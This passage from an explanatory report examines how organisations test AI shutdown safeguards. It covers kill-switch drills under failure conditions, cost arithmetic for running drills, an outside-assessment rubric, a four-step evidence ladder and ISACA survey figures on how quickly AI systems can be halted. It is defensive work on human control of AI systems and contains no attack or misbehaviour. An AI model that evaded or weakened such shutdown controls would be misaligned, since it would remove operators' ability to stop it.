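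For that reason, Srivastava recommends testing safeguards under load, during partial outages and while monitoring is failing. A backup switch needs testing while the main one is also failing, because the same fault could disable both. The hospital could tell the engineer halfway through a drill that the commands no longer work, and see whether she can disable the model's account instead.

Test results also lose their value when the system changes. Srivastava suggests listing the parts each result depends on and how critical each one is. After a small patch to a critical part, staff confirm that the result still holds. After a moderate change they repeat the test, and after a major one the old result no longer counts. If the hospital moves the referral model to a new server, September's drill is weak evidence that the switch still works, but new wording on the booking office's screen would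 not matter. This avoids unnecessary drills, but it relies on the list being complete. Small patches can also add up to a large change, and Srivastava leaves organisations to set their own limit on these. The method has a single author, who illustrated it with an invented refund agent, and nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions.

### Drills that cause outages

Live drills can cause the outages they are meant to prevent, just as Cloudflare's outage began when engineers used a kill switch for a routine purpose. But a drill usually exposes a fault that was already there, and the company can choose when to run the drill.

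Suppose there is a 10% chance that switching off the parcel assistant also crashes the tracking page. If the page crashes during a 6 am drill, the engineers watching restore it in a few minutes and 50 customers notice. If it crashes during an emergency on a December evening, when everyone is busy with the original fault, the outage lasts an hour and affects 3,000 customers. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that it will need to switch the assistant off within a year.

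| Choice | Calculation | Expected customers without tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Run the drill | 10% × 50 | 5 |
| Skip the drill | 10% × 30% × 3,000 | 90 |

In this example the drill is worthwhile if the chance of needing the switch is above one in 60 (50 ÷ 3,000). The calculation assumes that the drill would expose the fault and that engineers would then repair it. Even if the drill had only a 50% chance of exposing the fault, the company would be much better off running it.

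Staff can reduce the risk further by starting with a small test. The hospital could switch off the eye clinic's copy a week before the main one. A stockbroker can test the off switch on its trading program while the market is closed, though that would not show how the program stops with orders in progress.

Some systems need a working fallback before a live drill, because people could come to harm while the system is off. For example, if a hospital uses AI to read letters and has no nurses able to take over, a drill would be reckless. An emergency shutdown would do the same harm with no preparation, so the hospital should make sure nurses can read the letters and then hold the drill.

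Large AI providers have a different difficulty, because switching off a popular model for a half-hour drill would break thousands of other companies' products. They can take measurements during planned retirements instead. A provider has to close the retired model's endpoint anyway, so it can record when the last answer came from each region and each reseller. It would then know how long acting, spreading and confirming took, without causing any additional disruption. It would still have to test noticing and deciding in some other way.

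### Grading by outsiders

An outside assessor can rarely run a company's drills, but can check whether the company has run any. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, provide a rubric for such assessments. The assessor interviews people involved with a system, from executives to users, collects documents and data, and grades each item from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"). Each item gets one grade for the process the team followed and another for the outcome. For the item on responding to harm, the outcome grades are roughly as follows:

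| Grade | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| 1 | No system for responding, turning the model off or rolling it back |
| 2 | Basic safeguards and a rollback procedure, but perhaps no test of it and no assigned roles; no automated detection |
| 3 | A response plan with defined roles and automated alerts; staff have tested the rollback |
| 4 | A comprehensive response system with real-time monitoring, a tested rollback, and logs of incidents, decisions and outcomes |

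Under the scoring rules, a system with a single grade of 2 can't get the top overall rating but can still meet baseline expectations. That is reasonable for a tool that tags documents, but too generous for a model that ranks patients. The rubric also doesn't define "tested", so a company that tried its rollback once on a test system two years ago could claim the same grade 3 as one that uses it on the live system every month.

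Kim and colleagues tried the rubric on two real systems. At a large private firm, they interviewed four employees about a document-tagging tool that the firm had already decommissioned. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance that was still in testing. They also presented the rubric to six experts, who mostly found it sound and usable. The trials uncovered real problems, such as a tool that "no one was asking for", in the words of one of its designers. But the team collected no evidence on outcomes, and only the outcome grades distinguish a tested rollback from an untested one, so nobody has yet tried the part of the rubric that matters most for a shutdown.

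One of the experts could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to such an assessment. The accounting firm PwC sponsors the university centre that funded the research, and such firms would be natural candidates to carry out assessments. The sponsorship is a further reason to want an independent trial of the rubric on systems in live use, though it doesn't make the rubric wrong.

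Srivastava proposes a simpler ladder, with four steps, for a single safeguard. The safeguard is on the first step if it exists and on the second if someone has reviewed its design. It reaches the third when staff have measured it under difficult conditions and it has met a limit set beforehand, and the fourth when an independent party has verified the measurement. A team that tests its own switch can therefore reach the third step at most. In the invented drills above, the notes tool's switch missed its limit, so it would stay on the second step however good its design looked. This ladder is harder to pass with a token test than the rubric is, because it is stricter about who did the measuring and whether the result was good enough.

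### How experts rank playbooks and exercises

*AI Security Priorities*, the 2026 agenda that ranks response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, recommends tabletop discussions and practical exercises. The organisers collected possible priorities by interviewing senior experts. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then refined and scored the priorities at a workshop, and seven others judged how difficult each would be to carry out. The cost-effectiveness score combines importance, effort and how much work is already under way, so playbooks may rank high partly because few people are working on them. With so few raters, a slightly different group could easily have produced a different order.

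*AI Security Priorities* has twelve authors, three of whom work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations match Irregular's services, and independent reviewers checked it for bias. Its examples of these recommendations do not include playbooks, so the conflict probably matters less for the ranking of playbooks than for that of security testing, which came second.

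The agenda calls for exercises that clarify who may make decisions and give responders practice. It also calls for standard playbooks that organisations test before adopting them widely. Its example scenarios are model theft, inputs designed to fool a model, and tampering with training. An AI provider could add a scenario in which it must withdraw a popular product at short notice.

### What organisations report about themselves

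ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in IT audit, security, privacy and related fields, surveyed more than 3,400 of them worldwide. It asked how quickly they could "halt an AI system due to a security incident". The answers were:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Don't know | 56% |
| Within 60 minutes | 32% |
| More than 60 minutes | 7% |

The published answers add up to 95%. For Europe, ISACA (2026) surveyed 681 people between 6 and 22 February. Of these, 59% didn't know and 21% said within half an hour. The European answers come from the same poll, so they are not independent confirmation.

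In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, Tamim Ahmed reports that only 12% of the poll's respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Another 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). By comparison, 38% reported a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025.

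The two sets of answers also suggest that some respondents had little evidence for their estimates. Of all respondents, 32% said they could halt a system within an hour. Even if that group included everyone with a regularly tested process, at least 20% of all respondents gave that answer without one. Some may have good reason, for instance if their only AI system has a simple off switch, but others are probably guessing.

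All these figures are self-reports by individuals, and nobody timed a shutdown. A privacy officer who doesn't know how fast the company could halt its chatbot may have a colleague in engineering who does. Most respondents gave no estimate, so the survey doesn't support ISACA's suggestion that in most European organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour. The published question also leaves unclear when timing starts and whether every copy has to stop. Someone who thinks only of changing a setting could sincerely answer "within 60 minutes" even if finding a manager to approve the change takes two hours.

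Reports of a survey can overstate how confident respondents were. ISACA's press release says that 43% had "high confidence" in their organisation's ability to investigate and explain a serious AI incident, but ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) describes the same 43% as "completely or fairly confident". ISACA also sells AI courses and credentials, so it benefits when organisations worry about gaps in their skills.

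Even so, the high share of "don't know" answers is a bad sign, because these respondents work in the fields that are supposed to check such things. A better survey would ask when the organisation last switched off a particular live system, and how many minutes it took to confirm that every copy had stopped. Even an answer of "never" would be more informative than an estimate.
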